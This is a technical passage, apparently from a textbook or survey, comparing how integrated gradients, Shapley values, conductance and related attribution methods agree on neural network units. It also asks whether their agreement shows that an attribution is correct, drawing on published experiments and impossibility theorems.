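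## How much the methods agree in experiments

When the definitions of integrated gradients (IG), Shapley values and conductance don't guarantee that they agree, only experiments can show how closely they match on real networks. The result depends on how we measure agreement, because two methods can give attributions with the same signs or ranking but different magnitudes.

### Measures of agreement

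For the three-input unit max(0, x₁ − 1.2x₂ + x₃) at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, the IG values are (1, −1.2, 1) and the Shapley values are (0.767, −0.733, 0.767). Common measures give very different verdicts on this pair:

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matching signs | whether each input has the same sign in both lists | 100% |
| Rank correlation of signed values | order from most positive to most negative | 1 |
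| Rank correlation of magnitudes | order from largest to smallest, ignoring sign | −1 |
| Top-1 overlap | the single largest input by magnitude | 0% |
| Top-2 overlap | the two largest inputs by magnitude | 50% |
| Cosine similarity | the proportions of the two lists | 0.994 |
| Relative distance | length of the difference, divided by the length of the Shapley vector | 44% |

Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of two sets of values. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Integrated gradients (IG) and Shapley values both rank x₂ last by signed value, because only its value is negative. By magnitude, IG ranks x₂ first and Shapley values rank it last. The other two inputs tie under both methods, so the orders are opposite.

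Cosine similarity is 1 whenever one list is a positive multiple of the other, so it doesn't measure differences in scale. This suits methods whose values have different units. IG and Shapley values with the same baseline add up to the same total, so we can compare their values directly. For them, the relative distance of 44% is more informative than the cosine of 0.994.

With many inputs, rank correlation depends mostly on the unimportant ones. If two methods pick the same 10 inputs out of 1,000, in the same order, and rank the other 990 at random, the top-10 overlap is 100%, but the expected rank correlation is only about 0.03. The overlap is the better measure for finding the few units worth studying, but pruning the least important half of a layer requires agreement further down the list.

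### Six methods on tables, text and images

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first asked 25 data scientists at three US companies what they count as disagreement. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most looked for differences in the top features, their order or their signs. All but one said that the values from different methods are not directly comparable.

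That view is reasonable for LIME, which fits a linear model to a network's outputs near the input and reports the coefficients, but it is too pessimistic for IG and Shapley values with a shared baseline. Because of that view, none of the six measures that Krishna and colleagues (2024) built from the interviews compares magnitudes directly.

Four of the six measures use the top k features by magnitude, and the other two use the order of all the features or of a chosen set. The last two columns below give the values expected from two random rankings with random signs, with k = 5 of 7 features for COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, and k = 11 of 44 words for an average sentence from the news collection AG News.

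| Measure | Definition | By chance, COMPAS | By chance, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k found in both lists | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Rank agreement | share of the top k in the same position in both lists | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Sign agreement | share of the top k found in both lists with the same sign | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Signed rank agreement | share of the top k with the same position and sign | 0.07 | 0.01 |
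| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the orders | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs of features in the same order | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues found somewhat higher values for feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than for the other measures. Random rankings would also produce this pattern. Feature agreement on COMPAS can't fall below 0.6, because any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three.

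Sign agreement is easy to misread because it also counts a feature as a disagreement if only one method puts it in the top k. For the three-input unit with k = 1, sign agreement is 0 even though every sign matches.

Rank agreement is also strict in that it counts only features that hold the same position in both rankings. If one method orders five features A, B, C, D, E and another orders them B, C, D, E, A, only A has moved relative to the others. Feature agreement is 1 and pairwise rank agreement is 0.6, but rank agreement is 0 because no feature keeps its position. Krishna and colleagues also tried a weighted version that gives partial credit for nearby positions, which comes to 0.68 here.

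The experiments covered these data and models:

| Data | Task | Models |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 7 features | predict whether a risk algorithm rated a defendant high-risk | logistic regression, neural network, two kinds of tree ensemble |
| German Credit, 20 features | predict whether a loan applicant is a high credit risk | the same four |
| AG News | predict a news article's topic from a sentence | an LSTM, a recurrent network |
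| Images from PASCAL VOC 2012 | name the object | ResNet-18 |

The comparison included KernelSHAP, LIME, integrated gradients, gradient times input, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The four gradient-based methods don't work on tree-based models, so only KernelSHAP and LIME covered every model.

On the two tabular data sets, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with IG, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Much of this disagreement arises because the plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, whereas gradient times input and IG measure contribution.

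KernelSHAP and IG both measure contribution, so their disagreement is harder to explain by a difference in what they measure. On AG News, KernelSHAP had rank correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 with the other methods, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME. IG agreed less with KernelSHAP and LIME than with the other gradient-based methods. A correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 is better than chance, but the methods still rank the words very differently.

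Sampling error could explain part of the gap on text. KernelSHAP used 500 samples per sentence, or about 11 per word for a sentence of average length, although Krishna and colleagues found that more samples didn't change the attributions much. Sampling error is less likely to explain the gap on COMPAS, because seven features have only 128 coalitions and KernelSHAP used 2,000 samples.

Different baselines could also explain part of the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues don't report which baselines they used, so KernelSHAP and IG may have divided different totals among the features. Logistic regression would be a good place to check this, because its predicted probability is the output of a single sigmoid unit. With a shared baseline, IG and exact Shapley values can't rank two of its features in opposite orders by signed value, so any reversal would have to come from different baselines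 or sampling error.

Disagreement for the neural network was similar to that for logistic regression, or stronger. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models make it harder for each method to find the true explanation, so the methods produce different false ones. But exact methods can also disagree without either explanation being false, because they divide interactions differently. A neural network can have more of these interactions than a logistic regression.

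Krishna and colleagues also found stronger disagreement on German Credit than on COMPAS, and suggest that this is because more features can be ordered and signed in more ways. The rank agreement expected by chance does fall, from 1/7 on COMPAS to 1/20 on German Credit. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement have the same chance level for any number of features. These two measures showed no drastic overall change for neural networks on data sets with 7 to 128 features. However, KernelSHAP and LIME had much lower rank correlations with the other methods on the largest data set.

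On images, KernelSHAP and LIME had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95, while IG and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement may depend on how finely the image is divided, since KernelSHAP and LIME scored whole segments and the gradient-based methods scored single pixels.

But the experiment changed both the methods and the size of the pieces, so it can't separate the two effects. KernelSHAP and LIME can be expected to agree because both fit a linear model to the network's outputs with some segments switched off. IG and SmoothGrad measure different things, and a rank correlation over all pixels would be low even if they agreed on the most important 1%. The study doesn't compare KernelSHAP with IG on images.

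### What practitioners did about disagreement

Krishna and colleagues then ran an online study with another 25 people, 13 from academia and 12 from industry. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network's predictions and rated how far each pair agreed. In 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. For each pair of methods, the study used the defendant for whom the two rankings were most alike, so randomly chosen defendants would probably have produced more disagreement.

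Participants who saw any disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7.0%. In 38% of all cases, they answered "it depends". Some wanted to see the prediction and the feature values first, and others would have asked a subject expert.

The most common reasons for a choice had little to do with testing the explanation:

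| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The method has a better theory or a better or newer paper | 33% |
| The explanation fits intuition | 32% |
| LIME and SHAP suit tabular data | 23% |

Of the reasons participants gave for choosing IG, 86% were about its paper, and one participant mentioned its axioms. The axioms are a reason to prefer IG to SmoothGrad, which doesn't satisfy completeness, but not to fixed-baseline Shapley values, which satisfy the same five axioms. Relying on intuition is also risky, since a model may use something a person would not expect.

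Nineteen participants also described their own work, and 14 of them had seen methods disagree. Seven of the 14 had personal rules, such as using the best-documented package or, in one participant's words, "picking their favorite algorithm". Five had no way to resolve a disagreement, and two would measure how faithful each explanation was to the model. Krishna and colleagues' headline figure, that 86% of participants used ad hoc rules or didn't know what to do, is therefore 12 of these 14 people, not a share of all 25 participants.

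### Scoring one unit's influence on another

Krishna and colleagues studied attributions of a model's output to its inputs. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) uses IG inside image classifiers to find which units in one layer drive a chosen unit in the next. This is input attribution for a single unit, with the previous layer's units replacing the network's inputs.

They first cut images into patches and collect those that most activate the chosen unit, which they call the unit's concept. They then use integrated gradients with a zero baseline to score each unit in the previous layer, sum each unit's scores over the patches, and keep the units with the largest absolute totals.

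IG and Shapley values can rank inputs differently by absolute value, as they do with x₂ in the three-input unit. Ranking by signed value would remove this difference, but both methods would then put x₂ last, even though it strongly suppresses the unit.

To justify using IG, Cao and colleagues removed units from the previous layer and checked how many of the chosen unit's top patches stayed the same. A removed unit's absolute IG score correlated strongly with the change in the top patches. This supports IG for their purpose of finding the units that determine what another unit responds to.

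However, the test can miss some contributions. A unit that adds 5 to the chosen unit's activation on every patch gets a high IG score, but removing it lowers all the activations equally. If the chosen unit stays active, the same patches still activate it most, so the test shows no change.

Cao and colleagues also compared IG with other attribution methods, including SmoothGrad and GradientSHAP. GradientSHAP is an adaptation of IG, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence about Shapley values.

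### Important neurons in Pythia-1b

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of agreement on a unit's importance. Yao and colleagues looked for the neurons that the language model Pythia-1b uses to match a verb to its subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". They used the log-probability of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one as the output to explain. This equals the difference between the two logits, because the softmax normalization cancels out.

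Their main method was relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies a neuron's activation by a modified gradient. To calculate that gradient, RelP treats each nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier, set to its value on the actual sentence. As a check, they also scored the neurons with IG, using eight steps. In the fully trained model, the two methods shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. The model has 131,072 MLP neurons at each word position, so two random lists of 50 would almost never share any.

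The two methods agreed this closely despite using different baselines. RelP's baseline was zero activation, while IG's was the neuron's activation on a sentence with the opposite subject, such as "The key to the cabinet". When Yao and colleagues used IG's baseline with RelP, the top 50 neurons stayed in the same order.

This version of IG is IG-activations, not conductance. Yao and colleagues report that it took about two minutes per word position, compared with 40 seconds for RelP. It could only run this quickly by changing many neurons' activations at once.

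Methods that agree on the top-ranked neurons may agree less further down the list. Yao and colleagues compared two versions of RelP that differed only in whether the gradient could flow through other MLP layers. The versions shared 42 of their top 50 neurons (84%) but only 356 of their top 1,024 (35%). The overlap of 44 between IG and RelP therefore doesn't show that the two methods would agree on a longer list.

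The trained model may also be an easy case for agreement, because only about 31 neurons at the subject's position account for half of the effect on the verb, compared with about 555 early in training. When a few neurons stand out this clearly, methods with quite different formulas can find the same ones. Yao and colleagues compared RelP with IG only at the end of training, so the overlap could be lower when the effect is spread over more neurons.

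Yao and colleagues then built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, a component that moves information between words. All 18 neurons ranked in the top 35 under both methods. They had used RelP to find most of the candidates, so the neurons' high RelP ranks partly reflect how they were chosen. The high IG ranks are better evidence, because IG was used only as a check.

### The missing three-way comparison

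The experiments on trained networks differ in the question, the baseline and the meaning of "SHAP":

| Study | Question | Baseline | Type of SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | attribution of the model's output to its inputs | not reported | KernelSHAP, sampled |
| Cao and colleagues | input attribution of a unit, from the previous layer | zero activation for IG | GradientSHAP, gradient-based |
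| Yao and colleagues | importance of units | activation on the opposite sentence for IG, zero for RelP | none |

None of these studies compares Shapley values, IG and conductance on the same hidden units. Ghorbani and Zou compared Shapley values with conductance on the filters of Inception-v3, but they measured how quickly accuracy fell as they removed the top filters, which doesn't show how many filters the two rankings had in common. For example, if a network has two interchangeable groups of filters, two methods could rank different groups highest and do equally well. Dhamdhere and colleagues (2018) compared conductance with ablation and with simpler measures, but not with Shapley values.

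For now, we can compare the three methods by hand on small networks. In the earlier two-unit network with class score h₁h₂, conductance gave (0.25, 0.75), while Shapley values and straight-line IG both gave (0.5, 0.5). All the signs match, and the cosine similarity between conductance and the other two is 0.89. Rank correlation is undefined because Shapley values and IG give the two units equal credit.

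## Whether agreement is evidence that an attribution is correct

If two methods give a hidden unit similar scores, it is tempting to trust the scores more than if only one method had produced them. This inference rests on three premises:

1. The methods measure the same thing.
2. Their errors are independent.
3. They would seldom agree if they were wrong.

Suppose two methods each pick the most important of 100 units correctly 60% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other 99 units, both pick the right unit 36% of the time and the same wrong unit 0.16% of the time. When they agree, their choice is 99.6% likely to be right. But if they always make the same errors, they agree every time, and their choice is only 60% likely to be right.

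Whether an attribution is correct depends on what "correct" means. Exact Shapley values and exact integrated gradients (IG) are correct by definition as ways of dividing an output. It is an open question whether the scores also predict something else the user wants to know, usually how the output changes when someone changes a unit.

### Agreement that algebra guarantees

Methods can agree perfectly while measuring different things. For a unit in the first hidden layer, conductance is always proportional to the integrated gradients of the unit's activation, although conductance divides up a class score and the integrated gradients divide up the activation.

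Perfect agreement between methods that measure the same quantity can also be uninformative. Xie and Al-Moubayed used a linear classifier as a sanity check, and SHAP, IG and gradient times input had to agree on it whatever it had learned.

### Shared errors

A shared baseline can make several methods give misleading results in the same way. For the unit max(0, x₁ − 1.2x₂ + x₃) at (1, 1, 1), with the baseline (1, 0, 0), IG, gradient times input and Shapley values all assign x₁ a zero share. Yet setting x₁ to 0 lowers the activation from 0.8 to 0. The three results are correct relative to that baseline, but they mislead anyone who wants to know whether the unit depends on x₁.

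Methods can also share gradients. The usual sum for IG ends with the gradient at the input itself, which gradient times input also uses. Both methods then multiply by the input's difference from the baseline, so both tend to give high scores to inputs far from it.

Even methods with different formulas can agree on a misleading answer. For the two redundant units in min(1, h₁ + h₂), gradient times activation and single ablations both give each unit a score of 0, suggesting that neither matters, while integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each unit 0.5. Counting how many methods agree can't settle which answer to use, since two methods give each answer.

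### Attributions and measured effects in GPT-2 Small

In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed compared agreement between methods with the effects of interventions inside GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They used the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that features are easier to interpret than neurons. This autoencoder had a dictionary of 32,768 features for GPT-2's residual stream after layer 7.

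The linear and ReLU classifiers took as input the features at the last token of each sentence. The linear classifier was 76% accurate. The ReLU classifier was 74% accurate and used only 116 features, which had nonzero weights in the linear classifier and were active on at least 5% of validation sentences.

Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's attributions over 2,000 other sentences. In the ReLU classifier, the rank correlation between the magnitudes of these averages was 0.80 for IG and gradient times input, 0.62 for IG and SHAP, and 0.42 for SHAP and gradient times input.

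To measure a feature's effect, they increased it by an amount scaled to its usual size, converted the features back into activations, and ran the rest of GPT-2. The effect was the change in the difference between the two logits ("wonderful" minus "awful"). The table shows how well the attributions of all 116 features matched these effects. "Importance" is the rank correlation between magnitudes, and "direction" is the same for signed values. Asterisks mark results still significant after correction for multiple tests.

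| Classifier | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, IG and gradient times input (identical) | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | classifier weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| ReLU | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| ReLU | IG | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| ReLU | gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ranks. When the features were increased at every token rather than only the last, the correlation for importance in the ReLU classifier fell to 0.210 for SHAP and 0.152 for IG, and neither result was significant. The last-token figures are fairer because the attributions describe only that token.

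Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that they have found causally important features. For example, three methods agree perfectly on the linear classifier, but the signs of their attributions barely predict the direction of the effects. However, aspects of the study's design could also explain the low correlations.

### Why the correlations were low

The attributions explain the added classifiers, but the interventions measure effects on GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this deliberately to find out whether the features matter to the language model. An attribution can therefore be exactly right about the classifier and still fail the test. In the linear classifier, resetting a feature to its baseline changes the classifier's logit by exactly the feature's attribution, so a test on that logit would have given a perfect result. The correlation of 0.256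 thus partly measures how far the classifier and GPT-2 use the same features.

Averaging the signed attributions causes another problem, because the sign of the average can depend on which sentences are in the background. In the linear classifier, a feature's average attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean over the 2,000 sentences and its mean over the 100 background sentences. Both are random samples of the same data, so the expected difference is zero. Suppose a feature with weight 2 equals 1 on 10% of sentences and 0 on the rest. If it is active on 13 of the 100 background sentences, its average attribution is about 2 × (0.10 − 0.13) = −0.06. If it is active on 7, the average is about 0.06.

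The same cancellation affects SHAP in the ReLU classifier, because swapping the input and the background example reverses the sign of every share. Averaging absolute values would have avoided this. IG and gradient times input don't cancel completely in this classifier, but they use the same sentences as SHAP and so have much of the same sampling error. That common error can make the methods agree without helping them match the measured effects.

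The comparison also lacks exact Shapley values for the ReLU classifier, because Xie and Al-Moubayed took their SHAP values from DeepExplainer, the SHAP library's version of DeepSHAP. This classifier's logit is a weighted sum of single units, so DeepSHAP gives the same result as IG averaged over the 100 background examples as baselines. Their IG instead used the mean of those examples as its only baseline. Apart from numerical error in the 50-step integral, this difference in baselines accounts for the whole gap between 0.62 and perfect agreement. The nearly equal results of 0.279 and 0.278 come from the same method with different baselines.

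Attributions for individual sentences don't have the cancellation problem. On 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated features one at a time and compared the effects with SHAP values for the same sentence. Among the active features, the mean correlation for direction was 0.144 in the linear classifier and 0.094 in the ReLU classifier. These correlations are still low, though the mismatch between the classifiers and GPT-2 remains. The averaged attributions did much worse, at −0.311 and −0.438, but their signs are mostly noise, so doing better than them is only weak evidence that the attributions for individual sentences are correct.

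### Insertions and deletions

Natural sentences have no known correct attribution, so Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to change their sentiment. In one set of pairs they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, and in the other they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. They scored attributions by the probability that a changed feature ranked above a randomly chosen unchanged one, so chance is 0.5.

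| Score | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP for the edited sentence | 0.792 | 0.520 |
| Averaged SHAP, IG and gradient times input | 0.792 | 0.509 |
| Classifier weight | 0.610 | 0.503 |

The averaged attributions of the three methods are also identical in this test. The methods agree equally well on insertions and deletions, but they identify the changed features only after insertions, so their agreement cannot be used to detect the failure on deletions.

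The 0.792 should also be read cautiously, because the averaged attributions reach it using the same ranking for every sentence. A method can therefore do well without finding what changed in a particular sentence. The inserted clauses all have the same form and may change many of the same features each time.

Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. There may also be a simpler contributing factor. The features that responded to the deleted word may be inactive in the edited sentence, so an attribution for that sentence is unlikely to rank them highly. Attributions for the original sentence would better test whether SHAP can find those features.

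### Interventions on neurons

Tests that intervene on neurons can distinguish between methods whose rankings look alike. Yao and colleagues found that relevance patching (RelP) and IG-activations shared 44 of their top 50 neurons in Pythia-1b when the task was matching a verb to its subject. Arora and colleagues compared the two methods on the same task in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked neurons using 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the rankings by intervention on 40 new pairs.

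One test kept the top-ranked neurons and replaced the others' activations with averages, to see whether the model still preferred the correct verb. Another replaced only the top-ranked neurons' activations, to see whether the preference disappeared. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. RelP did better than IG in almost all settings, including tests on other parts of the model, and needed one backward pass where IG needed ten. The overlap found in Pythia-1b may not hold in Llama. Still, two methods that share most of their top neurons can't be assumed to do equally well.

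Arora and colleagues also report results from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well a method finds the parts of a model responsible for a task. These parts are attention heads, whole MLP blocks and the connections between them, so the benchmark doesn't rank single neurons. The score below is the gap between the behaviour of the selected parts and that of the full model, averaged over selections of many sizes, so zero is best.

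| Method | Choosing a name | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Single gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

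On the first two tasks, every method except random selection is nearly perfect. On the science questions, the two versions of integrated gradients differ widely, and a single gradient does at least as well as either. The name "integrated gradients" is therefore too vague to identify a method used inside a network, and averaging over more gradients doesn't guarantee a better result.

### Learning a ranking from interventions

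Another approach is to train the ranking directly on interventions. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives every component of a model a score. Each training step picks a random number k, leaves roughly the k highest-scoring components alone, and moves the others towards their activations on an altered input. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because k varies, the resulting single ranking should work for selections of any size.

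In September 2026, this method led the benchmark's official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. This score, which differs from the one in the table, is the average share of the original logit difference that the selected components preserve, and higher is better. A selection that exactly reproduced the model at every size would score about 1, so at 5.6 the selected components greatly exaggerated the model's preference.

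Arora and colleagues recognise this flaw and add a measure of how often the selected components still give the right answer, with more weight on small selections. On this measure, their method beats IG for some kinds of component and is close behind for others. Drawing small values of k more often during training puts it ahead of IG. The large lead on the leaderboard therefore overstates the method's advantage for someone who wants a small set of components that reproduces the model's behaviour.

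Arora and colleagues' comparison of rankings gives some support to treating agreement as evidence. Their new method agreed with the better-performing alternatives, which included direct interventions, a gradient method and other trained rankings. It disagreed with the weaker gradient methods, mostly about MLP blocks rather than attention heads. Agreement between methods that work so differently is more informative than agreement between two averages of the same gradients, but the methods aren't fully independent. Arora and colleagues prove that after a single step of ordinary gradient descent, their method's scores would equal those of a weighted form of IG, shifted by a constant, so only further training can move the scores away from IG.

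### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what anyone can infer from an attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, averaged over the baseline examples if there are several. Linearity here means that when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the same attribution as it would if its own function were the whole model. IG and SHAP satisfy both conditions.

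The theorem concerns someone who sees only a feature's attribution for one example and must decide between two descriptions of the model's behavior nearby, such as that the output rises or that it falls as the feature increases. A decision rule's score for each description is its lowest probability of being correct over all the models that fit that description. A coin toss scores 0.5 for both, a total of 1. Under the theorem, no decision rule based on the attribution can have a total above 1.

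A function of one input is enough to see why:

f = x/2

g = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1.5)

Both f and g go from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, so every complete method gives x a credit of 1 for each function. Conductance does too if x is the activation of the only unit in a layer. But near x = 2, raising x raises f and lowers g, so the methods' agreement gives no information about the direction of a small change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, there is a model with that behaviour for which every complete and linear method gives the feature that value.

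The theorem requires a class of models rich enough to include functions like these, as ReLU networks are, and a baseline that isn't confined to the neighbourhood in question. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish that trained networks behave this badly. The theorem limits how far IG and SHAP results can be used to predict local changes. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a different claim, since IG and SHAP do satisfy completeness and linearity.

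Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attribution methods could be used to tell if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better than chance on images. So two methods can both fail at a task neither was designed for, even if both have a strong theoretical basis.

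The theorems leave several options open:

- For a linear model, the usual attribution methods recover its behaviour exactly.
- For sufficiently small changes, the gradient is reliable wherever it exists.
- For larger changes, running the model on enough nearby inputs gives the answer directly.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs the last option needs if the output's rate of change is limited. Suppose the output changes by at most one unit per unit of a feature, and we want to detect a change of 0.01 somewhere within 0.05 of the feature's current value. With n random test points, the probability of detecting it is at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, or 92% for five points. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs.

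Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't apply to Matryoshka attribution, because the method optimises a result the user chooses instead of satisfying completeness. They are right, but the method could still be unreliable, so its rankings need testing on new examples.

### What a sound check needs

The attribution and the intervention should apply to the same output of the same model. If the attribution divides a classifier's logit, the test should measure the intervention's effect on that logit. A separate experiment can then establish whether the classifier and the language model use the same features.

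Attribution and ablation also need the same baseline, so ablation should set a unit to the activation that the attribution method uses to represent the unit's absence. If an attribution averages over 100 background examples, the ablation should average over the same 100. Signed attributions should be compared with ablation effects one example at a time, because averaging across examples first could cancel positive and negative values.

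Testing only one unit at a time can miss units that replace each other. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". They switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers and then removed different subsets of the six. The table gives the average KL divergence from the original predictions:

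| Neurons removed | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None of the six | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest neuron and one other | 0.65 |
| Those two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

If these neurons were ablated one at a time, none would appear to matter. By contrast, in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Distinguishing the two cases requires testing both single neurons and groups.

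A simple test of a group's Shapley values compares their sum with the average of two changes in the output, the fall when the group is removed from the full set of units and the rise when it is added to the baseline. The sum and the average are equal if no interaction involves more than two units, which is also the condition under which paired sampling is exact. This wouldn't be a fair test of conductance, which depends on the path of the activations.

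Some effects may need attributions to groups as well as tests of groups. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions to single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that group attributions can avoid this problem. It describes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a result about highly complex models, but the function g above has only two linear pieces between the baseline and the input.

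Interventions can test whether agreement is evidence that an attribution is correct. Within one network, researchers could intervene on units that several methods score alike and on units that the methods score differently, then measure the effects. If agreement is evidence, the attributions should predict those effects better for the units on which the methods agree. Xie and Al-Moubayed report agreement and accuracy only for the whole set of features, so their results can't show whether this is true.
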